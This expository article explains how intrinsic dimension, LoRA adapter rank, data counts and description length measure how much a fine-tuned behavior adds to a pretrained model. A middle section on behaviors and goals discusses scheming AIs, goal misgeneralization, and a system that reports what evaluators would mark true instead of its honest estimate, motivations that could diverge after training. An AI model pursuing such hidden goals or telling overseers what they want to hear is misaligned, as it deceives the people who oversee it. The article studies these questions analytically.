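# Intrinsic dimension, adapter rank and example counts as measures of how complex a fine-tuned behavior is

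## Measuring how much a behavior adds to a pretrained model

Developers first train a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, on a very large body of text. They can then train it to adopt a new behavior, such as answering in French or declining certain requests, usually with far less data and computation. The amount required varies between behaviors and can serve as a measure of complexity. A behavior is complex, relative to a model, to the extent that training must add information the model does not already contain.

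Researchers measure how much information a behavior adds to a pretrained model by counting trainable parameters, training examples, prompt words or bits of program code. The counts help indicate how many resources a developer needs to adapt a model. They also matter in a theoretical dispute over which goals an AI system might acquire. Several arguments in that dispute assume that training favors simple solutions, and what follows from that assumption depends on what "simple" means.

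### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of connected processing units, and its weights (written θ) are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the model's errors.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first stage, pretraining, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains the model further, either on a much smaller set of chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A model learns almost everything it needs to write French during pretraining,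 so fine-tuning may only have to elicit that ability.

### Loss as a length in bits

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one given probability near 1 has a loss near 0.

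These bits are the length of a real message, which arithmetic coding can produce. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible symbol, each as wide as the symbol's probability. If the first letter is A and the model gave A a probability of 0.45, the sender keeps the segment from 0 to 0.45. The next letter, I, has a probability of 0.6 after A, so the interval shrinks to the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. At the end of the text, the interval's width equals the product of all the probabilities, and any binary number that picks out the interval identifies the text. An interval of width 1/8 takes about three binary digits to pick out, because each digit halves the interval. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the text exactly.

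Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that converting a model's loss to compressed length adds at most 2 bits for a whole text, however long. They also prove the converse that a compressor whose outputs preserve the alphabetical order of its inputs yields a next-token predictor that is at least as good. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptographers believe, the converse fails without the ordering condition. Measurements of fine-tuning only convert loss to bits, so they don't depend on the converse.

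Measuring how complex a behavior is requires choosing whether to count the size of the pretrained model. The same choice arises in text compression. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard tool gzip. When they included the weights, at two bytes each, the figure for Llama 2 rose to 1,408.9%. The 8.9% figure is the right one for a receiver who already has the model, and the 1,408.9% figure is right for a receiver who doesn't.

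### Shortest descriptions, with and without the model

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the general idea in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard examples. A string of 10,000 ones and the first 10,000 binary digits of π both have very low complexity, because a short program can print each of them. A string of 10,000 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

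The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a pretrained model's weights, θ, then K(x|θ) is the information x requires beyond what the model supplies. The absolute complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x without any input.

A behavior is not a single string. It covers an unlimited range of inputs, and a system can perform it well or badly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore ask for the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, the performance threshold δ, with or without access to a model. Up to small constants, the absolute and conditional quantities stand in a fixed relation:

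K(x|θ) ≤ K(x) ≤ K(x|θ) + K(θ)

The left-hand inequality holds because a program can ignore the model, and the right-hand one holds because a program can begin by writing out the whole model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove the corresponding result for tasks. The gap between the two measures can therefore be as large as the description of the model, which may be about 10¹¹ bits for 7 billion weights at 16 bits each.

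The behavior "answer in French" illustrates, with invented numbers, how much a pretrained model can shorten the program a behavior requires. A program written from scratch needs at least a dictionary and a grammar. A dictionary of 50,000 entries, at 20 characters an entry and 8 bits a character, takes 8 million bits, and the program also needs a way to choose what to say. If the programmer has a model with plenty of French in its pretraining data, one sentence is enough: "Answer in French." It takes 136 bits as plain text, and arithmetic coding with the model's own probabilities can reduce that. If the three words and the full stop had probabilities of 1/1024, 1/4, 1/32 and 1/2, the sentence would take 10 + 2 + 5 + 1 = 18 bits.

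The behavior "reply to every message with the same 200 random digits" takes about 664 bits to describe from scratch, plus a line of code to print the digits. It still takes about 664 bits given the pretrained model, because no amount of pretraining helps to predict random digits. The digits are more than ten thousand times simpler than French on the absolute measure, but French is more than thirty times simpler on the conditional measure. Arguing that training prefers the simpler behavior would therefore lead to opposite predictions depending on the measure.

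### The constant that depends on the machine

Eighteen bits seems too low, because some code has to give the model the sentence and run it. Whether that code counts depends on the machine, or programming language, in which the shortest program is written.

By the invariance theorem, any two general-purpose languages agree on the complexity of every string to within a constant C. Grünwald and Vitányi prove it using LISP and Java. A compiler written in LISP can translate Java programs. Putting this compiler in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program that prints x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction.

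The constant C becomes negligible as strings grow longer, but for one short object it may be larger than everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard the statement that a particular string has a certain complexity as not very meaningful on its own. Rankings are more reliable, but only if the differences are large. If a's complexity exceeds b's by more than 2C bits in one language, a is also more complex than b in the other, but the order may reverse if the gap is smaller.

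The constant that depends on the choice of machine matters more for conditional complexities than for absolute ones, because conditional complexities are the ones researchers hope will be small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who prove the invariance theorem for tasks, use Python as their machine and don't count the length of its libraries. They acknowledge that anyone could move an entire adaptation program into a library and report a length close to zero. They avoid doing this, which is reasonable in practice but is a convention rather than part of the mathematics. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a broader doubt in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Discussions of simplicity in AI often dismiss the choice of machine because it "only adds a constant", and Carlsmith finds it unclear when such constants matter to the argument.

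A theorist can choose a reference machine with the pretrained model built in. On that machine, the absolute complexity of French is what everyone else calls its conditional complexity given the model. The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant may be as large as K(θ), so the guarantee constrains nothing. The choice between absolute and conditional complexity therefore needs a substantive reason.

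### Why every practical number is an upper bound

Even on a fixed machine, no program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one did, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first with complexity at least m. That program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus roughly 2 log₂ m bits to describe m. For large m the total is less than m bits, which is a contradiction, because no program shorter than m bits can print a string with complexity at least m.

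People can search for short programs, and the length of any that works is an upper bound on the complexity. Failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists, because there is in general no way to tell whether the shortest has been found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that both points also hold for task complexity.

A low measurement is therefore more informative than a high one. If a short prompt makes a model answer in French, the behavior has low complexity given that model, and no later discovery can change that. If the shortest program found for another behavior is long, the behavior may be complex or the search may have been poor. Comparing two upper bounds is unreliable for the same reason, since more searching could lower either one.

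Absolute complexity is even harder to estimate because it requires finding the shortest program that performs the behavior without a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not attempt this, so they cannot directly measure how much information a model contains about a task. That information is the difference between the two complexities, and it is perhaps the most useful quantity to know.

### Behaviors and goals

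A behavior is a way of responding to inputs that an evaluator can test and score. A goal is the purpose those responses serve. The same behavior can serve different goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. They learned to get there competently, but when the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often missed it and continued to the end, apparently because they had learned to move right rather than to seek the coin.

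On the training levels, "move right" and "get the coin" earn the same score, so a complexity measure that relies on this score cannot assign them different numbers. It gives the complexity of the simplest policy that passes, whichever goal that policy pursues.

Better feedback during training does not fully remove the ambiguity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather, including facts that its developers cannot observe. An honest system would report its own best estimate, but training could also produce a system that reports whatever the evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems receive perfect marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce the honest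 system. The theorem does not establish how likely the honest system is, and a preference for simplicity might determine which system is more likely.

The stakes are higher when motives lead to different behavior only after training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, lists three kinds of motivation that can fit the same training equally well: a drive toward reward or being selected, a long-term aim that scoring well in training helps achieve, and a patchwork of narrow habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that these may lead to radically different behavior in deployment.

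*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if someone can, the available measures apply to behaviors, since each of them requires a score. To draw conclusions about a goal, a researcher needs something more, such as test inputs on which the candidate goals lead to different responses.

### Simple from scratch or simple given the model

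The premise that training favors simplicity has some support. Carlsmith's preferred reason is that an algorithm that uses fewer of a network's weights leaves the rest free for other work that improves the score. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which Carlsmith reports but has not examined in depth, also suggest that randomly chosen weights are more likely to implement simple functions than complicated ones.

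Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "simplicity". "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language chosen, which is the same problem as the machine constant. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. Either can be absolute or conditional on what the model already represents. Carlsmith, following Evan Hubinger and colleagues, holds that the conditional version is the relevant one for comparing the goals a capable model might acquire, because any such model has to represent concepts like honesty and reward whatever its goal.

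The case for the conditional version is strongest for fine-tuning, which starts from θ and does not have to teach the model French again. It is weaker for behaviors that form early in pretraining, when the model has little that a new behavior could reuse. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in small steps and does not search for shortest programs, so a behavior with a short description given θ might still be hard for training to reach. Whether the conditional numbers predict what training does is therefore an empirical question.

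Researchers have four main ways to get them, all of which take the pretrained model as free.

- **Parameters:** count the fewest trainable numbers, or the smallest adapter (a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model), with which training reaches δ.
- **Data:** count the examples that fine-tuning needs to reach δ, or the bits needed to transmit those examples with the model as predictor.
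- **Prompts:** leave every weight alone and find the shortest input, in words or in trained vectors that stand in for words, that elicits the behavior.
- **Whole programs:** add up the bits of everything the adapted system needs beyond the pretrained model and the machine, including the script and any data, adapter or prompt, and take the shortest total that reaches δ.

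## Intrinsic dimension, or how many trainable numbers a task needs

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but a task may not need that many trainable numbers. Some researchers measure a task's complexity by the smallest number of free parameters with which training can learn it. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) connects this measure to the minimum description length principle, under which the best of several equally accurate models is the one with the shortest description. On the paper's account, anything that lets a model learn a task with fewer trainable numbers lowers the task's conditional complexity.

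This number is usually called intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced it and a way to measure it, using networks that had not been pretrained. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) then applied the method to pretrained language models.

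### Counting what training has to get right

Li and colleagues begin with a problem that involves no neural network. Training must find 1,000 numbers such that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred add up to 2, and so on to the tenth hundred. Many lists qualify, because raising one number in a group and lowering another by the same amount leaves the sum alone. Each group has 99 independent ways to change without breaking its sum, so the solutions form a flat surface of 990 dimensions inside a space of 1,000. The remaining ten dimensions correspond to the ten sums, which are all that training has to get right. The intrinsic dimension is this remainder:

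D = d_int + s

Here D is the number of weights and s is the dimension of the set of solutions.

A search along a few random directions can succeed if the set of solutions has enough dimensions. In three dimensions, a random line almost surely misses a given line, but a random plane almost surely crosses it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion of Co-dimension* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for flat solution sets. A random slice of d dimensions meets the set with probability 1 if d is at least D − s, and with probability 0 if d is smaller. In the example with ten sums, the slice therefore needs at least ten dimensions.

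Nobody can write down the set of solutions for a real network, so Li and colleagues use the rule in reverse and look for the smallest random slice in which training succeeds.

### Training inside a random slice

The method replaces the network's D weights with a formula that contains only d trainable numbers, written z:

weights = θ₀ + Pz

1. Freeze the starting weights θ₀.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length 1, and freeze P as well.
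3. Set all d numbers in z to zero, so that the network starts exactly at θ₀.
4. Train. At each step, compute the gradient (the direction of change that reduces the error) for all D weights, multiply it by the transpose of P to get a gradient for z, and update only z.
5. Record the performance, then repeat with a larger d until the performance reaches the threshold.

Changing one number in z moves all the weights together, in proportions given by P and fixed from the start. Training can in general reach any setting of the weights if d equals D, but only a ten-dimensional slice through θ₀ if d is 10.

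Li and colleagues first required the same performance as full training, but the resulting dimension varied widely. It was nearly as high as D when the fully trained network was very well tuned, and it dropped sharply when the restriction happened to improve performance slightly. They settled on d90, the smallest d that reaches 90% of full performance. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%.

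The projection P also has to be chosen at random before training. Otherwise, someone who had the fully trained weights could give P a single column pointing from θ₀ to those weights, and one trainable number would be enough for any task. P would contain all the information about the task, just as an adaptation program can be hidden in a software library.

### Results without pretraining

Li and colleagues measured d90 on control problems and image classification, including MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

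| Task | Network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (inverted pendulum) | fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Make a simulated humanoid walk | fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Play Pong from the screen image | convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| MNIST with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

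"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" concludes that balancing a pole is about 100 times easier than classifying digits. Comparisons between such different tasks are shaky, because 90% of a game's reward and 90% of a classifier's accuracy may not represent the same degree of success. Comparisons within one dataset are more reliable. For example, when the digit images are given random labels, the labels are unrelated to the images and the network has to memorize them. This takes about 250 times as many trainable numbers as learning the real labels.

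The measure depends on the network as well as the task. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, because its design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbors. The convolutional network, which relies on neighboring pixels, needed 1,400 instead of 290.

Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, weight counts differed by a factor of 24 but d90 by a factor of only 1.33. Araya and colleagues derive a similar pattern mathematically for a two-layer "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher" network from unlimited data. With k inputs, R teacher neurons and M student neurons, the student has M(k + 2) weights and an intrinsic dimension between R(k − 2) + M and R(k + 1) + M. For 100 inputs, 5 teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, that is between 590 and 605 out of 10,200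 weights. Doubling the number of student neurons adds 100 to the dimension and doubling the number of teacher neurons adds about 500, so in this example the dimension depends mostly on what the student has to learn.

Their exact definition requires a random slice to succeed with probability 1, so any bounded set of solutions gets the full dimension D. A standard penalty on large weights makes the set bounded, which raises the intrinsic dimension in this example from about 600 to 10,200. Araya and colleagues suggest accepting near-solutions, or requiring only that a slice succeed with high probability. They note that the threshold Li and colleagues used already has this kind of tolerance.

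### Why the projection needs a shortcut

The matrix P contains D × d numbers, which is impractically many for a language model. RoBERTa-Large, which Facebook released in 2019, has about 355 million weights, and Aghajanyan and colleagues calculate that a dense P for it would take 1.42 terabytes to store at d = 1,000.

They use the Fastfood transform instead, as Li and colleagues did for their larger networks. It behaves much like multiplication by a dense random matrix, but the computer never writes that matrix out. It multiplies z by a product of simple matrices, M = HGΠHB, which act from right to left:

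- B flips the sign of each entry at random.
- H, a Hadamard matrix, mixes all the entries together.
- Π shuffles them.
- G multiplies each entry by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution.
- H mixes them again.

Every entry of a Hadamard matrix is 1 or −1, so a program can multiply a vector by it using only additions and subtractions. The program replaces each pair of entries (a, b) in the vector with (a + b, a − b), then repeats this with different pairings. A vector of 1,024 entries takes ten rounds and produces 1,024 outputs. The program runs the whole pass again with new random choices, stacking the results until it has an output for every weight.

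Fastfood's computation grows as D log d instead of the dense matrix's D × d, so at d = 1,000 it needs about a hundredth of the computation. Its storage grows only as D. Li and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass through the projection for 60 million weights, with d at 1% of that number. Fastfood took 0.79 seconds. They extrapolated a time of 4,399 seconds for the dense matrix because it did not fit in memory.

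### Starting from a pretrained model

Aghajanyan and colleagues changed θ₀ to θ, the weights of a pretrained model, so z describes only the change from that model. Experiments on small image classifiers in *The Goldilocks Zone* show that intrinsic dimension depends on the starting weights. This dependence is desirable in a measure of conditional complexity.

The two main tasks were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000. For every model and dataset, the researchers tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, each with four learning rates (the size of the training steps). The new output layer that produces the yes-or-no answer was also trained within the random slice, so d counts all the trainable numbers.

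| Pretrained model | d90 on MRPC | d90 on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These figures come from a version of the projection that lets training scale each layer separately. A simpler version gives equal or higher figures and ranks some of the models differently. RoBERTa-Large needs 207 trainable numbers on MRPC, or one for every 1.7 million weights. The threshold is fairly low on a yes-or-no task, where guessing already gets about half the answers right, but the result is still striking because the directions in the slice were chosen at random rather than for the task.

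To see where the low dimension comes from, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and saved a copy every 10,000 updates. They then measured d90 for six tasks on each copy that they could fine-tune successfully. d90 fell steadily throughout pretraining, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. Because they computed the threshold separately for each copy, and later copies generally reached higher accuracy after fine-tuning, later copies generally had to meet a higher threshold, yet they needed fewer dimensions. This is the expected result if pretraining stores information that the tasks can reuse.

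Easier tasks also had lower intrinsic dimensions at every stage. Yelp Polarity, which asks whether a review is positive or negative, needed fewer dimensions than ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. The gap is more notable because the target for each task was 90% of the model's score with full fine-tuning, and that score is lower on ANLI.

Larger pretrained models also needed fewer dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared published models from eight families, including BERT, T5 and XLNet, and found that d90 on MRPC fell as the number of weights rose. They report the same trend on other datasets. The evidence for the effect of size is weaker than for that of pretraining, because the models also differ in their training methods. Among models of about 100 million weights, the training method made a considerable difference, and RoBERTa's gave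 the lowest dimensions. They could not afford to train one kind of model at many sizes, which would have isolated the effect of size. Li and colleagues found that extra weights left the intrinsic dimension almost unchanged without pretraining, but extra weights in pretrained models seem to hold knowledge that reduces what fine-tuning has to add.

### A task in less than a kilobyte

Sending someone a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large normally means sending all its weights, which take 1.42 gigabytes at four bytes each. With the random-projection method, a recipient who already has the pretrained model needs only z and the random seed used to regenerate P, a total of d + 1 numbers. For MRPC, that is 207 numbers, which take 828 bytes, or 6,624 bits. QQP takes about 3.1 kilobytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore interpret d as the minimal description length of the task within the framework of the pretrained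 model.

Li and colleagues had made a similar argument for their MNIST classifier, which shrinks from 793 kilobytes to 3.2 kilobytes. A second seed regenerates its starting weights, so the recipient needs no trained model. Not counting the code that builds and runs the network, 3.2 kilobytes is an upper bound on the classifier's absolute complexity. No short seed can regenerate RoBERTa's pretrained weights, so 828 bytes bounds only the conditional complexity, given those weights.

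Converting d to bytes requires choosing how many bits to store per number, because a number of unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they count degrees of freedom, which differ from bits by a constant factor such as 32. Storing each MRPC number in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve the length to 414 bytes, provided accuracy did not drop.

The experiment with random labels shows roughly how loose the conversion from d to bits can be. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. The network needed 190,000 trainable numbers to reproduce 90% of the labels. At 32 bits each, those numbers take about 6.1 million bits, so the estimate from d is at least 36 times too long.

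The seed adds only one more number, and Li and colleagues found that lucky and unlucky projections gave similar results. Neither team counts the code for Fastfood and for running the model, which the recipient also needs. That omission is small compared with a gigabyte of weights but large compared with 828 bytes.

The search over learning rates does not lengthen the message, because the recipient gets the finished numbers and does not repeat the training. The search took 400 training runs for each pair of model and dataset, which are not counted in the description length. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their figures upper bounds and think the true dimensions are probably much lower, since random directions are a crude way to search for a solution.

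### Random projection in newer work

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, applied fixed random projections to bert-tiny, a very small pretrained model with 4.4 million weights. They froze most of the weights, leaving 413,314 for the projection to change, and trained the model to classify the sentiment of sentences. They defined success by training loss instead of accuracy. Half of the runs succeeded at 1,792 dimensions with one kind of projection and at 2,560 with another, which are 0.43% and 0.62% of the weights the projection could change. For two small image networks without pretraining, the corresponding figures were 14% to 32%. Cheng and colleagues warn that this comparison is not controlled and that the bert-tiny result may not carry over to large language models.

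Their theoretical work helps explain why the starting point matters so much. Near a solution, the loss rises steeply in some directions and barely at all in others. In simulations, they changed only the direction from the starting point to the solution, keeping the distance and the steepness fixed, and the number of dimensions required changed by a factor of up to 37. A model may thus have a low intrinsic dimension for a task because its weights are already right in the few directions where errors raise the loss most.

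For models with billions of weights, researchers usually combine random projection with an adapter. In *Uni-LoRA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assign each weight of a LoRA adapter to one of d groups and train a single number per group. This takes fewer operations than Fastfood, and in their tests on four language tasks it was faster and slightly more accurate than Fastfood. With about 520,000 trainable numbers, which take up about 2.1 megabytes at four bytes each, Mistral-7B scored 68.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 67.0% after full fine-tuning of its 7.2 billion weights. Li and colleagues did not search for the smallest d that works, so 520,000 is an upper bound on how many trainable numbers the task needs, even with their method.

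Prasad and colleagues dropped the random projection because training inside a random slice is difficult in larger models. Instead, they varied the size of a LoRA adapter and counted its trainable numbers. They also varied the task rather than the model, training the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems with different kinds of worked solutions. To reach 63% accuracy on the training problems, the model needed 1.49 million trainable numbers when the solutions were short programs that a computer then executed, and 5.2 billion when the examples gave only the final answer. It needed 3.9 million with brief written explanations, and 2.7 billion when half of those explanations led to wrong answers.

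The larger figures are hard to interpret as amounts of information. An adapter stores two matrices for every weight matrix it modifies, so at full size it contains more numbers than the model itself. Storing 5.2 billion numbers would take more space than a complete new set of weights.

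## The smallest adapter that installs a behavior

In large models, researchers usually measure LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Developers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but an adapter's size can also measure a behavior's complexity. The smaller the adapter that reaches the performance threshold, the less the behavior adds to the pretrained model.

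### How LoRA works

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x with d_in entries into an output vector Wx with d_out entries. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W independently. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix, where r is the rank. The constant α is often 32.

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the output changes from Wx to Wx + α(a·x)b. The adapter computes one number, a·x, which is large when the input points in the direction a, and adds b to the output in proportion to that number. An adapter of rank r adds up the effects of r such pairs of directions. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves like the pretrained one. Dividing α by r keeps the first updates about the same size at every rank.

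A contains r × d_in parameters and B contains r × d_out, so an adapter for one matrix has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

The total still runs into the millions because a language model has many wide matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with four matrices for attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and three for the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Within one layer, d_in + d_out adds up to 81,920 over the seven matrices, so a rank-1 adapter on all 224 matrices has about 2.6 million trainable numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., 2025) gives the total as 3 million. Rank cannot go below 1, so a smaller adapter has to leave some matrices out or be built differently.

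### What the minimal rank counts

*Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines a task's LoRA-based intrinsic dimension as the smallest rank at which some pair of matrices A and B brings the loss within a chosen tolerance of the target. Training may fail to find such a pair even when one exists, so the smallest rank that works in an experiment is an upper bound on the intrinsic dimension.

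Rank counts the independent directions in which an adapter can change one matrix. It doesn't measure how many matrices the adapter changes or how wide they are. A rank-1 adapter has about 2.6 million trainable parameters in Llama-3.1-8B but about 8.4 million in Qwen2.5-32B. A behavior could therefore have a lower minimal rank in a larger model and still need more trainable parameters there.

Rank is also a coarse measure. A behavior that needs 200 well-chosen numbers and one that needs 2 million may both have a minimal rank of 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Minimal rank can separate behaviors that need a lot of new information, but perhaps not those that need little.

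Counting LoRA's trainable parameters gives a finer scale, but it overstates the size of high-rank adapters. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, so many parameter settings produce the same weight change. A rank-r change to one matrix has only r(d_in + d_out − r) degrees of freedom. At full rank, half of a square matrix's adapter parameters are redundant, so the largest counts from Prasad and colleagues overstate how much their adapters could change.

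### When a low-rank adapter matches full fine-tuning

Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. In the supervised experiments, the models learned from examples of instruction following and worked reasoning. High-rank adapters had much the same learning curves as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up for a while, then kept learning but more slowly, and the higher the rank, the later this slowdown came.

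Thinking Machines Lab gives two conditions for LoRA to match full fine-tuning. First, the adapter has to cover all layers, especially the MLP matrices, which hold most of the weights. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although each had about 250 million trainable parameters. Second, the adapter's capacity has to exceed the amount of information in the data. In reinforcement learning on math problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

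The second condition makes minimal rank depend on the amount of training data. *Practical LoRA Research* (2025), by the model-hosting company Baseten, describes training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to write clinical notes. With 1,000 examples, every rank from 1 to 64 scored about as well as full fine-tuning. With 30,000 examples of the same task, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind while rank 8 and above kept up. Full fine-tuning had learned more from the larger dataset, so an adapter needed a higher rank to match it.

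Baseten also found no rank at which performance suddenly became good enough. After training on 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.013 bits per token. With such a smooth curve, the minimal rank depends on the performance threshold the researcher chooses.

### How many bits an adapter can hold

Schulman and colleagues assumed that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, a figure from earlier work with synthetic facts. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters directly by training them to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Pretraining doesn't help to predict such a sequence, so if the adapted model can encode it in 300 bits, training must have stored the other 404.

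They added sequences until the total stored stopped growing. These are the results for a small model with 2.2 million weights:

| What training could change | Trainable numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 |
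| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 |

Two adapters with the same number of trainable parameters can differ in capacity by half, depending on which matrices they change. The measured capacities were still rising slowly when training ended, so they are lower bounds. A rank-1 adapter on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights reached 2.5 bits per parameter.

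The rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the text in typical fine-tuning datasets takes about 1 bit per token to store, so this adapter could memorize roughly 5 million tokens word for word. Learning the general pattern in the data should take fewer bits.

An adapter's capacity does not depend on what the model already knows. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a model with random weights, and at first it stored only 0.71 bits per number, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model, because the random model's outputs were too small for it to make any confident prediction. With one extra trainable number to multiply the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per number on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Capacity therefore limits how much information an adapter of a given size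 can add to install a behavior, though a behavior that builds on the model's existing knowledge may use almost none of that capacity.

### TinyLoRA and the 13-number adapter

If reinforcement learning works at rank 1, it may also work with far fewer than 2.6 million trainable parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single trainable parameter.

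They start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and Σ contains the strength with which W carries each input direction to its output direction. The strongest few are the matrix's main directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, keeps the top r of them frozen and trains only an r × r matrix R placed between them:

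W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

R recombines the main directions, so that an input that W would send out along one of them can also go out along another. It has r² numbers, however wide W is. TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁, …, P_u:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training sets only the weights v₁ to v_u. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments, so each P is a random 2 × 2 matrix, and changing v₁ scales all four entries of P₁ together. This still requires at least one trained number per adapted matrix. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiment, has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, so it needs at least 196 numbers. To use fewer, several matrices share the same v. With one number per group, 13 numbers are enough if each is shared by about 15 matrices.

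As with random projection, the developer only has to send the trained numbers and a seed, because anyone with the pretrained model can compute U, Σ and V from its weights. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take 26 bytes, or 208 bits. But when Morris and colleagues compared adapters of equal size in bytes, storing fewer numbers at 32 bits worked better than storing more at 16.

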